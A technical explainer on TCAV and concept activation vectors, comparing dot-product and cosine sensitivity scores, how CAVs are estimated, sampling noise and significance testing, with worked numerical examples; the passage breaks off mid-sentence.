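# Cosine and dot-product measures of how sensitive a neural network is to a concept

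## Concept directions and the TCAV score

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each animal on a fixed list, by passing long lists of numbers through a series of layers. These internal numbers have no labels, so they don't directly explain why a classifier called a picture a zebra in terms a person would use, such as stripes, legs or grassland. Concept-based interpretability research tries to connect the numbers to these human concepts. One standard method represents a concept as a direction in the space of internal values, then measures how the output changes when the values move in that direction.

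Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced this method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018. They named the direction a concept activation vector (CAV) and the procedure Testing with CAVs (TCAV). Many explanations of image classifiers at the time were saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a single prediction. A saliency map may highlight a zebra's flank, but it doesn't show whether the stripes, the colour or the outline mattered. TCAV gives a number for a whole class of pictures and for any concept the user can illustrate with examples, without retraining the network.

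### Activations, gradients and angles

Cutting a trained classifier at layer $l$ splits it into two parts. The first part, $f_l$, takes an input $x$ and produces the layer's activation, a vector of $m$ numbers. The second part takes the activation and produces a logit for each class, which is the raw score before the network converts scores into probabilities. The function $h_{l,k}$ gives the logit for class $k$, so if class $k$ is "zebra", the zebra logit of a photograph $x$ is $h_{l,k}(f_l(x))$. In image networks, the layer's values usually form a three-dimensional block, which Kim and colleagues flatten into a vector.

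The gradient, written $\nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x))$, is also a vector of $m$ numbers. Each entry is the rate at which the zebra logit changes as one activation changes and the others stay fixed. Two zebra photographs usually have different gradients, because the part of the network after layer $l$ is usually nonlinear.

Comparing a gradient with a concept direction takes only a little geometry, and a layer with two activations is enough to show it. The vector $(3, 4)$ has length $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. Dividing it by 5 gives $(0.6, 0.8)$, which has length one and points the same way. The dot product of two vectors multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so a gradient of $(2, 1)$ has the dot product $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2.0$ with $(0.6, 0.8)$. The dot product also equals the two lengths multiplied together and then by the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between the vectors:

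$$a \cdot b = \|a\| \, \|b\| \cos\theta$$

The gradient $(2, 1)$ has length $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, so the cosine is $2.0 / 2.24 \approx 0.89$ and the angle is about 27 degrees. A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, 0 that they are orthogonal (at a right angle), and −1 that they point in opposite directions. If both vectors are nonzero, the dot product and the cosine have the same sign. Making the gradient ten times as long multiplies the dot product by ten but doesn't change the cosine.

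### From example photographs to a score

To test a network's sensitivity to stripes, an analyst first collects photographs of striped objects and a set of random photographs for contrast. Together these form the probe set. The striped photographs need not come from the network's training data, and "striped" need not be a class the network was built to recognise. The sets can be small. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine in one test, and *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) gives an average of about 50 examples per concept in Broden, an annotated image collection used in many of these studies.

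The analyst runs every photograph in the probe set through $f_l$, records the activations, and trains a linear classifier to separate the striped ones from the random ones. The classifier has a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$, and it labels an activation $a$ as striped when $w \cdot a + b > 0$. The original software defaults to a linear support vector machine, according to Wenkmann and Garreau. Logistic regression is another common choice, and some estimators use no classifier. The classifier rarely separates the two groups perfectly, and *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) gives 80 to 95% as the typical accuracy.

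The boundary between "striped" and "not striped" is the flat surface where $w \cdot a + b = 0$. For any two points $a$ and $a'$ on it, subtracting one equation from the other gives $w \cdot (a - a') = 0$, so $w$ is orthogonal to every direction along the boundary. This makes $w$ the boundary's normal, and it points to the striped side. This normal is the CAV. Kim and colleagues scale it to length one, $v_C^l = w / \|w\|$, where $C$ stands for the concept, because its original length depends more on how the classifier was fitted than on stripes. A weight vector of $(3, 4)$ would give the CAV $(0.6, 0.8)$ from the example above.

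Next comes the sensitivity itself. For each zebra photograph, the analyst computes how fast the zebra logit changes as the activation moves a small step $\epsilon$ along the CAV:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x) + \epsilon\, v_C^l\big) - h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v_C^l$$

This is the directional derivative of the logit along the CAV. As the right-hand side shows, computing it takes only one gradient and one dot product per photograph. Kim and colleagues call it the conceptual sensitivity; we call it the dot-product score. With a gradient of $(2, 1)$ it equals 2.0, so a step of 0.01 along the CAV raises the zebra logit by about 0.02. The step is taken in activation space, without editing the photograph, and there may be no photograph that would produce the shifted activation.

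Finally the analyst counts. If $X_k$ is the set of zebra photographs, the TCAV score is the fraction of them with a positive dot-product score:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|}$$

Four imaginary zebras, all measured against the CAV $(0.6, 0.8)$, show the arithmetic:

| Gradient | Dot-product score | Cosine score | Angle | Counts as positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
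| (2, 1) | 2.0 | 0.89 | 27° | yes |
| (20, 10) | 20.0 | 0.89 | 27° | yes |
| (4, −2) | 0.8 | 0.18 | 80° | yes |
| (−1, 0.5) | −0.2 | −0.18 | 100° | no |

Three out of four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Li points out in *Detecting Concepts* that the count depends only on whether the angle is below or above 90 degrees. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) interpret a score near 1 as a mostly positive influence, near 0.5 as neutral, and near 0 as mostly negative.

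A score of 0.8 means that a small step towards stripes would raise the "zebra" logit for 80% of the photographs. It doesn't measure how much the logit would rise, or what share of the evidence for "zebra" comes from stripes. A "neutral" score of 0.5 can arise in very different ways. The concept may strongly raise the logit for half the photographs and strongly lower it for the rest, or it may have tiny effects that fall on either side of zero by chance.

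### The significance test

Any two sets of photographs yield a CAV, even two random ones. In a layer with thousands of activations, a linear classifier can separate almost any fifty points from any other fifty, so a perfect fit on the probe set is not evidence that the CAV represents a concept. Its dot products with the gradients still give a TCAV score.

Random directions can even produce extreme scores. If the part of the network after the cut is linear, as it often is after the second-to-last layer, the gradient is the same for every photograph. All photographs then get the same dot-product score, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1, whatever the direction. A single score of 1 is then little evidence that the network is sensitive to the concept, because a random direction would score 1 about half the time.

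Kim and colleagues guard against this by repetition. They keep the striped photographs, swap in a different random set, train a new CAV and compute the TCAV score again, typically 500 times. If stripes really matter, the scores should agree with one another. A two-sided t-test then compares their mean with 0.5, using

$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{s / \sqrt{R}}$$

where $\bar{T}$ is the mean of the $R$ scores and $s$ is their standard deviation. The test is two-sided because a concept that reliably lowers the logit is as much of a finding as one that raises it. An analyst who tests many concepts will get some false alarms by luck, so Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. They divided by two, which would turn a threshold of 0.05 into 0.025. Li's advice is to divide by the number of concepts, and for twenty concepts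 that gives 0.0025.

Later work often replaces the fixed value of 0.5 with a random baseline, which is the distribution of scores from CAVs trained to separate two sets of random photographs. Li recommends using at least ten random sets. Nicolson and colleagues train 30 CAVs per concept and compare them with random CAVs at a significance threshold of 0.01, using Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances. They find that the mean random score is often very close to 0.5, so the two versions of the test frequently agree. The random baseline is still better because it also shows how much the scores of meaningless directions vary in the layer being tested.

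A baseline must be independent of the scores it is compared with, and dependence is easy to miss. *TCAV NLP*, a tutorial for the widely used interpretability library Captum, tests positive adjectives against five sets of neutral text in a film review classifier. It then runs a t-test between the "positive" and "neutral" scores from the same five concept classifiers. In the example classifier in Captum's documentation, *Concept-based Interpretability*, the neutral direction is the concept direction reversed. With that set-up, each neutral score is one minus the matching positive score, provided no directional derivative is exactly zero. The t-test then repeats the test against 0.5 but counts every run twice, which makes the $t$ value too large by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$.

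Even a sound significance test cannot detect a flaw in the striped photographs, because every run uses the same ones. If most of them happen to show clothing, the same error affects every run. A statistically significant result can also reflect a small effect. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 over 500 runs, a mean of 0.52 is more than four standard errors from 0.5 and is therefore significant.

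### Early results on image classifiers

Kim and colleagues tested the method on two image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3, using concepts for colours, textures, objects, gender and race, none of which were among the networks' class labels. As common sense would suggest, red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Other results pointed to bias in the networks. The female concept was highly relevant to the class "apron", and the ping-pong ball class was sensitive to a concept for a particular race, which agreed with other researchers' earlier finding. For dumbbells, the arms concept scored higher than the other concepts it was compared with, which fits older visualisations in which a network's picture of a dumbbell included an arm holding it.

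In one GoogLeNet layer, the dotted concept had a high TCAV score for zebras but failed the significance test. Among the CAVs that passed, the one for striped was consistently the most important.

Many of these scores come from relative CAVs, which are trained against rival concepts instead of random photographs. To test stripes, for example, the analyst can train the classifier to separate striped textures from dotted and meshed ones. A high score then means that the logit rises in the direction from the rivals towards stripes, which is a narrower result than "stripes matter". Agreement with common sense is also weak support for a method, because an analyst would have accepted many other plausible answers. A separate experiment with captions written into the images provided a stronger check.

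### Encoded and used

Training a CAV produces two kinds of evidence, which are not interchangeable. The linear classifier's accuracy on held-out photographs shows whether the concept can be read from the layer's activations. The dot-product score shows whether the output responds when the activations move in the concept's direction. Schnoor and colleagues likewise distinguish between a concept that is encoded in the network and one that the network uses for its prediction.

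A network can encode a concept that its output does not depend on. Suppose a layer again has two activations, the second is always high for striped photographs and low for all others, and the zebra logit is twice the first. The classifier then separates the photographs perfectly, and its CAV is $(0, 1)$. The gradient is $(2, 0)$ everywhere, so its dot product with the CAV is zero, even though the layer fully encodes stripes. Conversely, a classifier trained on two random sets of photographs does no better than chance on new ones, yet the gradient will almost always have some component along its CAV. The output is then sensitive to a direction that represents no concept, so it is worth checking held-out accuracy before interpreting a sensitivity.

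Real networks also show a gap between what can be read from their internal representations and what affects their output. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from the representations of BERT, an early language model, and measured the effect on its word predictions. How well a classifier could read a property did not correlate with how much the predictions depended on it. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for the relation between a thing and its parent category. A linear map could recover the relation in all four models studied, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions it identified often only weakly affected the predicted words. Neuroscientists met the problem earlier. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites work on human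 vision in which an object's category could be read from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object.

Low accuracy is harder to interpret than high accuracy. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses that a linear classifier can fail even when the information is present, because no flat boundary can pick it out. Kim and colleagues therefore treat their accuracies as a lower bound when estimating at which layer a network has learned a concept. Their classifiers could detect colours throughout the networks, and detected people and objects more accurately in the higher layers.

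Sensitivity is better evidence than accuracy that a network uses a concept, but it is local. A directional derivative describes the response to a very small push along the CAV, starting from a photograph's existing activation. Elazar and colleagues instead removed the information entirely and measured the effect on the output. The two tests can disagree, because a logit may barely respond to a slight increase in stripes and still fall sharply when all information about stripes is removed.

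### The sign and the size

The TCAV score uses only the signs of the dot-product scores. Kim and colleagues chose this count because it is easy to interpret across a whole class, but wrote that "one could also use a different metric that considers the magnitude" of the sensitivities. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for estimating how real-world concepts affect language models, replaces the count with the directional derivative, mapped to the range from −1 to 1. Captum returns an average dot product alongside the count, but its code does not normalize the CAV, so the average depends on the CAV's length.

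The choice between the cosine and the dot product matters when the size of the sensitivity is used as well as its sign. In the table above, the zebras with gradients $(2, 1)$ and $(20, 10)$ are equally sensitive to stripes by the cosine, but the second is ten times as sensitive by the dot product. The TCAV score can't be used to choose between the measures, because they have the same sign for every photograph and so produce the same count.

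## Estimating the concept direction

The dot-product and cosine scores both compare the gradient with the CAV, so an error in the CAV's direction affects both. For a sensitivity score, the CAV should point in the direction the activation moves when a photograph gains stripes and nothing else changes. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, measure this direction by taking pairs of pictures that differ only in the concept and subtracting one activation from the other. Analysts rarely have such pairs, so they estimate the direction from unmatched photographs.

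A seemingly small error in the CAV can change the cosine score a lot. If the CAV is off by an angle $\delta$, a gradient orthogonal to the true direction can still have a cosine score as large as $\sin\delta$. For example, a CAV whose cosine with the true direction is 0.89 is off by about 27 degrees, so an output that doesn't respond to stripes at all could get a cosine score of $\sin 27^\circ \approx 0.45$.

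### Classifier weights and mean differences

Write $a_i$ for the activation of photograph $i$, with the label $t_i = +1$ if it is striped and $t_i = -1$ if it comes from the random set. The usual CAV is the weight vector of a linear classifier, which Pahde and colleagues call a filter. Logistic regression finds it by minimising

$$\sum_i \log\!\left(1 + e^{-t_i (w \cdot a_i + b)}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

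and a linear support vector machine by minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max\!\big(0,\; 1 - t_i (w \cdot a_i + b)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

where $n$ is the number of photographs. In both cases the first term penalises photographs on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and the second, whose strength $\lambda$ the analyst chooses, keeps the weights small.

The simplest alternative needs no classifier. It subtracts the mean activation of the random photographs from the mean activation of the striped ones:

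$$v = \bar a_{+} - \bar a_{-}$$

Wenkmann and Garreau trace this difference of means to a 2019 Cambridge dissertation by Martin.

Pahde and colleagues arrive at the same direction by another route. A classifier predicts the label from the activation. Their pattern-based CAV reverses this and predicts the activation from the label, as $a_i \approx t_i h + b$, where $b$ is now a vector. The least-squares solution is

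$$h = \frac{1}{n\,\sigma_t^2}\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(t_i - \bar t)$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar t$ are the means over all photographs and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the labels. Each entry of $h$ is the covariance between one activation and the label, divided by that variance. When the label takes only two values, $h$ is parallel to the difference of means.

Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, subtract the mean of all the photographs, instead of the mean of the random ones, from the mean of the striped ones. This changes only the length, because

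$$\bar a_{+} - \bar a = \frac{n_-}{n_+ + n_-}\,(\bar a_{+} - \bar a_{-})$$

with $n_+$ striped and $n_-$ random photographs. For a concept that is either present or absent, then, the difference of means, the pattern-based CAV and FastCAV are the same vector once scaled to length one. The real choice is between that vector and a classifier's weights.

### Why classifier weights tilt

Suppose a layer has two activations. Stripes raise the first, and brightness, which is unrelated to stripes, raises both equally. The best way to detect stripes is to subtract the second activation from the first, which cancels out brightness, so a classifier will learn weights close to $(1, -1)$. But adding stripes to a photograph moves the activation along $(1, 0)$. The classifier's direction is 45 degrees away from this, even though it is the right direction for separating images with stripes from images without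 them.

Pahde and colleagues work out the tilt for a more general case. Stripes add $(1, 0)$ to the activation. Each activation also has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and an unrelated signal of variance 1, which they call a distractor, acts along the direction $(\sin\tau, \cos\tau)$. Changing the second weight doesn't affect the average gap between the striped and random groups, but it does affect how widely each group spreads around its average. The spread is smallest when

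$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{\sin\tau\cos\tau}{\sigma^2 + \cos^2\tau}$$

The tilt disappears only when the distractor is parallel or orthogonal to the concept. At $\tau = 45°$ with very little noise, the ratio approaches −1, as in the brightness example. They prove that a smaller spread gives logistic regression a higher expected likelihood, and that it gives a support vector machine a wider expected margin if the sample is large and a flat boundary still separates the groups perfectly.

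The same effect appears in the formula for Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical classifier that Schmalwasser and colleagues use to connect the two families:

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\bar a_{+} - \bar a_{-})$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within each group. If the activations vary equally in every direction, $\Sigma^{-1}$ only rescales the difference of means, so the classifier gives the same direction. Otherwise, $\Sigma^{-1}$ turns the CAV away from directions in which the activations vary a lot. Schmalwasser and colleagues need the equal-variance assumption to show that their fast estimator matches a classifier, and they call their assumptions strong. The equal-variance assumption amounts to assuming there are no distractors of the kind Pahde and colleagues worry about.

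### Sensitivity where there is none

Pahde and colleagues use a second two-dimensional example to show how the tilt affects a score. A linear model separates class A from class B with the weights $(1, -1)$, so its gradient is $(1, -1)$ for every input. Some inputs in class A contain a concept that moves the activation along $(1, 1)$. Since $1 \times 1 + (-1) \times 1 = 0$, the concept has no effect on the output. They fit CAVs to inputs from class A with and without the concept, while rotating a distractor through 180 degrees. The pattern-based CAV gives a score of zero at every angle, but the score from the support vector machine rises and falls as the distractor rotates, even though the model and the concept stay the same.

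Some numbers make this concrete. Let the noise in the first activation have variance 0.5 and the noise in the second, which also carries the distractor, variance 1.5. The concept raises both by 1. The second activation is less reliable, so a classifier fitted to plenty of data gives it a third of the weight of the first:

| Direction used as the CAV | Dot-product score | Cosine score | Accuracy at detecting the concept |
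|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), difference of means | 0 | 0 | 76% |
| (3, 1), classifier, distractor in the second activation | 0.63 | 0.45 | 79% |
| (1, 3), classifier, distractor in the first activation | −0.63 | −0.45 | 79% |

The gradient is the same everywhere, so the $(3, 1)$ CAV gives a TCAV score of 1 and the $(1, 3)$ CAV a score of 0. An analyst using the first would report that the concept always supports class A, and an analyst using the second would report that it always opposes class A. Both CAVs detect the concept more accurately than the correct direction does. Switching between the dot product and the cosine doesn't help, because the error is already in the CAV.

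### Evidence from trained networks

Pahde and colleagues tested whether real networks behave like this by inserting concepts into pictures. They stamped a date onto some photographs of skin lesions and brightened some X-rays of children's hands. They also used FunnyBirds, a generator of cartoon birds built from interchangeable parts. The pattern-based CAV had a higher average cosine with the true direction than a support vector machine's CAV on all three datasets and in all 13 convolutional layers of the image network VGG16. The support vector machine was better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it. Rescaling the activations before fitting brought the classifier CAVs closer to the true direction, but not as close as the pattern-based one.

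The design of this comparison somewhat favours the pattern-based CAV, so the result is unsurprising. The comparison judges CAVs against the change in activation between a picture with the concept and the same picture without it, and a difference of means estimates the average of those changes. This is still the right standard for a sensitivity score, which is meant to describe what happens when the concept is added.

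The FunnyBirds experiment, described in full in an earlier version of Pahde and colleagues' paper, tests the scores themselves. A single part defines each of the ten classes. Four classes have a yellow beak of a particular shape, and six have wings of a particular shape and colour. The generator picks the remaining parts at random for each picture, so a network can only recognise a class by its defining part. Each class has 500 training pictures and 100 test pictures. The team trained VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0 on the training pictures and computed CAVs at the last convolutional layer, using the pattern-based method and four linear models: lasso, ridge regression, logistic regression and a support vector machine.

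They report the distance of the TCAV score from 0.5, averaged over the ten classes, so the best possible result is 0.5. The pattern-based CAV reached 0.5 on all three networks. The linear models reached it on ResNet18 but not on VGG16 or EfficientNet-B0. Maps of the sensitivity at each position in the picture suggest that noise caused the difference. In VGG16, the map for a wing concept had the correct positive values on the wing, but noisy negative values elsewhere outweighed them, so the total had the wrong sign. In ResNet18, the positive sensitivity spread over the whole 7 × 7 grid, so there was less irrelevant area to contribute noise.

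All the scores in this experiment, including the poor ones, passed a two-sided t-test against the random baseline. The tilt is much the same in every run, so the t-test can't detect it. The experiment also judged scores by their distance from 0.5, which treats 0 and 1 as equal, so a CAV that consistently pointed the wrong way would have looked perfect. And because the network had to use every concept tested, the experiment could not check for false sensitivity, the error in the two-dimensional example.

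In a separate experiment that doesn't depend on the paired yardstick, Pahde and colleagues trained networks on the skin lesion photographs with a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma pictures, which encouraged the networks to treat timestamps as a sign of melanoma. They then trained each network further with a penalty on the squared dot product between the gradient and the timestamp CAV. If the CAV points the right way, this should make the network ignore timestamps. On test pictures that all had a timestamp, VGG16's accuracy was 0.28 before the penalty. It rose to 0.36 with the support vector machine's CAV and to 0.69 with the pattern-based one, with a drop of 0.02 on clean pictures. The advantage was much smaller in other networks. ResNet50 rose from 0.51 to 0.68 with the support vector machine's CAV and 0.71 with the pattern-based one, and a vision transformer reached 0.72 with logistic regression's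 CAV and 0.73 with the pattern-based one.

This is a good case for using the difference of means in sensitivity scores, though Pahde and colleagues still recommend classifier weights for deciding whether a picture contains a concept. However, the difference of means ignores a distractor only if the distractor is equally common in both groups. If the striped photographs show more grass than the random ones, the CAV will partly represent grass, and adding more data from the same sources won't fix this. Concepts that tend to occur together cause the same problem.

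### Sampling noise

A CAV also depends on which random photographs the analyst happened to draw. For the difference of means the size of this effect is easy to derive. With the striped photographs fixed, only $\bar a_-$ varies, and the variance of a mean of $N$ independent draws is the variance of one draw divided by $N$. Wenkmann and Garreau add up the variances of all the entries of the CAV and get

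$$\mathrm{Var}(v) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_z)}{N}$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_z)$ is the total variance of the activations of random photographs. Doubling the number of random photographs halves the variance. They prove that the variance for logistic regression also falls in proportion to $1/N$ when $N$ is large, assuming among other things that the fitted weights settle on a limit.

They tested this on images, tables, text and combinations of images and text, computing 50 CAVs at each of several values of $N$ between 10 and 300 and repeating the whole procedure ten times. They then fitted curves of the form $a/N + b$, in which $b$ is a floor that more random examples do not lower. For an early layer of the image network ResNet-50, the curves give:

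| Estimator | Fitted variance | At N = 10 | At N = 300 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 7.24/N + 0.011 | 0.73 | 0.035 | 21-fold |
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.100 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 7-fold |
| Support vector machine | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 1.6-fold |

An exact $1/N$ law would give a 30-fold reduction. The difference of means comes fairly close, but the support vector machine, TCAV's original default, hardly improves. Wenkmann and Garreau describe the $1/N$ decline as universal, but their fit for the support vector machine doesn't support that over the range they tested. The fitting procedure is a likely cause. Schmalwasser and colleagues describe it as non-deterministic, so even the same photographs can give different CAVs.

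In further tests, logistic regression CAVs were more stable with stronger regularisation (a larger $\lambda$) and with more concept examples. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a larger concept set can still be poor if its examples don't represent the concept. For a stable direction, they recommend the difference of means with as many random examples as the budget allows. A stable CAV doesn't guarantee a stable TCAV score, because the score depends on signs.

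### What noise does to a score

Sampling noise makes scores vary from run to run, and it also makes them smaller on average. Let $c$ be the average cosine between CAVs from independent runs, each scaled to length one. The mean of these CAVs then has length $\sqrt{c}$, because the expected dot product of two independent vectors is the dot product of their means. A cosine score is a dot product between the CAV and the gradient's direction, so its average over runs is

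$$\text{average cosine score} = \sqrt{c}\,\times\,\text{cosine between the gradient and the mean CAV}$$

The dot-product score shrinks by the same factor.

| Average cosine between runs | Factor by which scores shrink | Angle between a typical CAV and the mean CAV |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 63° |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 51° |
| 0.6 | 0.77 | 39° |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 27° |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 13° |

Noise in a concept activation vector (CAV) shrinks the score, so a network could be equally sensitive to two concepts and still score lower for the one with the noisier CAV. An analyst can remove most of this shrinkage by averaging the unit-length CAVs from many runs and scaling the result back to length one. Averaging does not remove any tilt away from the true concept direction, because all the runs share it.

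### FastCAV in practice

Schmalwasser and colleagues compared the estimators on eight image networks, using 48 texture concepts, 60 pictures per concept and 30 random sets of 60 pictures. FastCAV was on average 46 times, and up to 64 times, faster than a support vector machine. The second-to-last layer of one large vision transformer has over a million activations, and computing a CAV there took about 6 seconds with FastCAV instead of 252 with the support vector machine. For another network, the support vector machine had not finished all the layers after four days.

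FastCAV's speed didn't make it less accurate. Averaged over layers, it correctly classified 82 to 95% of held-out pictures, depending on the network, compared with 81 to 93% for the support vector machine. Among the networks where both methods finished, FastCAV was slightly ahead on all but one. This seems to conflict with the better separation that Pahde and colleagues found for classifiers, but with 120 pictures and hundreds of thousands of activations, a classifier can easily fit chance patterns in the sample.

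The cosines are more revealing:

| Network | FastCAV, between runs | Support vector machine, between runs | FastCAV with support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| ResNet50 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| EVA-02-L/14 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.84 |

A support vector machine's CAV agrees better with FastCAV's than with another CAV from its own method. This is probably because Schmalwasser and colleagues gave both methods the same random pictures, so the two CAVs share much of their sampling noise. If so, a cosine of 0.8 to 0.9 between them shows that the methods give similar results on the same data, but doesn't show much about how close either CAV is to the true direction.

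By the formula above, noise would shrink the support vector machine's scores for Inception-v3 to about 58% of their noise-free size on average, and FastCAV's to about 89%. Averaging 30 runs would raise the support vector machine's figure to about 97%. In a repeat of one of Kim and colleagues' experiments on GoogLeNet, FastCAV and the support vector machine ranked the concepts for "ladybug" consistently, and the FastCAV scores usually varied less between runs.

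Schmalwasser and colleagues advise using at least 60 examples per concept because accuracy stays high above that number, but a stable direction can require more. If the concept pictures stay fixed and the noise is spread over many activations, the cosine between difference-of-means directions from two runs is roughly $1/(1 + k/N)$, where $N$ is the number of random pictures and $k$ is a constant. The Inception-v3 cosine of 0.80 at $N = 60$ gives a $k$ of about 15, so a cosine of 0.95 would require roughly 300 random pictures.

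### What to record before scoring

The first number to record is the CAV's accuracy on photographs not used to estimate it. Schmalwasser and colleagues held out half of their 120 pictures of each texture for this. A difference of means has no fitted boundary, so they place one at $v \cdot a = v \cdot \bar a$, which is halfway between the two group means when the groups are equal in size. With equal groups, guessing gives 50%, and a CAV that does little better isn't worth scoring. The 79% classifier in the two-dimensional example shows that high accuracy, though necessary, doesn't guarantee the right direction. It is therefore worth computing both a classifier CAV and a difference of means, each averaged over runs. If the two give scores of opposite sign, the analyst should look for a distractor before reporting either.

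The second number is the average cosine between CAVs from repeated runs, reported with the estimator and the number of examples used. Each run needs a new random set. It should also use a different subset of the concept photographs, because keeping them fixed, as Schmalwasser and colleagues did, leaves out the noise from the concept examples. Thirty runs give 435 pairs to average. In a layer with thousands of activations, two unrelated directions have a cosine near zero, so even an average of 0.3 is far above chance. At that average, though, a single CAV is typically more than 50 degrees from the mean direction.

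## Choosing between the dot product and the cosine

Once an analyst has a CAV, the next decision is whether the lengths of the two vectors should count. Write $g$ for the gradient at one input, $w$ for the CAV at its original length and $\theta$ for the angle between them. Their dot product is $\|g\|\,\|w\|\cos\theta$, and dividing it by $\|w\|$ gives the dot-product score:

$$S = \frac{g \cdot w}{\|w\|} = \|g\|\cos\theta$$

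TCAV's usual sensitivity score is the dot product of the gradient and a concept vector already scaled to unit length. The cosine also divides by the gradient's length, so the dot-product score equals the cosine score times that length.

| | Raw inner product | Dot-product score | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | $g \cdot w$ | $g \cdot w \,/\, \lVert w\rVert$ | $g \cdot w \,/\, (\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert)$ |
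| Equal to | $\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert\cos\theta$ | $\lVert g\rVert\cos\theta$ | $\cos\theta$ |
| Changes with the CAV's length | yes | no | no |
| Changes with the gradient's length | yes | yes | no |
| Possible values | any number | from $-\lVert g\rVert$ to $\lVert g\rVert$ | from −1 to 1 |

The dot-product score is the rate at which the logit changes as the activations move in the concept direction, in logits per unit of distance in activation space. The logit rises fastest along the gradient, at a rate equal to the gradient's length. The cosine score is the dot-product score divided by this maximum rate. With a cosine of 0.89, a small step towards stripes raises the logit 89% as fast as a step of the same size along the gradient.

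The CAV's original length is usually worth discarding. In a support vector machine, the gap between the two margins is $2/\|w\|$, so a concept whose photographs lie close to the random ones gets a long CAV and a large raw inner product. In a difference of means, the length is the distance between the two group averages, so concepts far from the random photographs get the long CAVs instead. The raw inner product is at least interpretable with a difference of means. It estimates how much the logit would change if the activation moved by the whole gap between the average random photograph and the average striped one, but it does so by extrapolating the slope at one point over what may be a long distance.

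The bias from the CAV's length affects anyone who ranks concepts by the average in Captum, which the software labels "magnitude". The code's comments define magnitude differently, as the sum of the positive products divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the products, and the CAV's length would cancel in that ratio. The ratio can't be negative, so a negative magnitude in the output shows that the software computed the average.

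### What must agree and what can differ

Dividing by a positive length does not change a number's sign, so all three measures give the same TCAV score and the same result in any significance test on that score.

Normalisation can change a ranking only if the factor it removes differs between the things being ranked. At one input and one layer, every concept is compared with the same gradient $g$, and $\|g\|\cos\theta_A > \|g\|\cos\theta_B$ exactly when $\cos\theta_A > \cos\theta_B$, so the dot-product score and the cosine score put concepts in the same order. The raw inner product may order them differently because it also depends on the length of each CAV. For example, with a gradient of length one, cosines of 0.5 and 0.4 and CAV lengths of 1 and 2 give raw products of 0.5 and 0.8, which reverses the order.

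Inputs ranked by their sensitivity to one concept share a CAV but have different gradients, so the raw inner product and the dot-product score give the same ranking, while the cosine can give a different one. For a CAV of $(1, 0)$, an input with the gradient $(3, 4)$ has a dot-product score of 3 and a cosine of 0.6, and an input with the gradient $(1, 0)$ scores 1 on both, so the two measures rank the inputs in opposite orders. The same example applies to two classes at a single input, because each class's logit has its own gradient.

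| Comparison | Raw inner product and dot-product score | Dot-product score and cosine score |
|---|---|---|
| Sign at one input; TCAV score | same | same |
| Order of concepts at one input | can differ | same |
| Order of inputs, for one concept | same | can differ |
| Order of classes at one input, for one concept | same | can differ |
| Order of concepts by their average over inputs | can differ | can differ |
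| Order of layers or models | can differ | can differ |

Using the cosine to compare layers or models removes differences in gradient length, but unrelated directions have smaller cosines in layers with more activations.

### When averages disagree

Suppose concept A has the CAV $(1, 0)$ and concept B has $(0, 1)$. A class has three photographs. The gradient is $(10, 1)$ for one of them and $(0.1, 1)$ for the other two.

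| Gradient | A, dot product | B, dot product | A, cosine | B, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | 10 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| (0.1, 1) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| (0.1, 1) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| Mean | 3.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Every score is positive, so both concepts have a TCAV score of 1. A has a much higher mean dot product than B, but B has a higher mean cosine.

Both means are valid, but they measure different things. The mean dot product measures how fast the class's average logit would rise if every photograph's activation moved a small step along the concept. For A, this rate is 3.4 logits per unit, nearly all of it from one photograph. The mean cosine measures how close the concept is, in a typical photograph, to the direction that raises the logit fastest. B is almost exactly that direction in two photographs out of three.

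The gap between the two means has a simple formula. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

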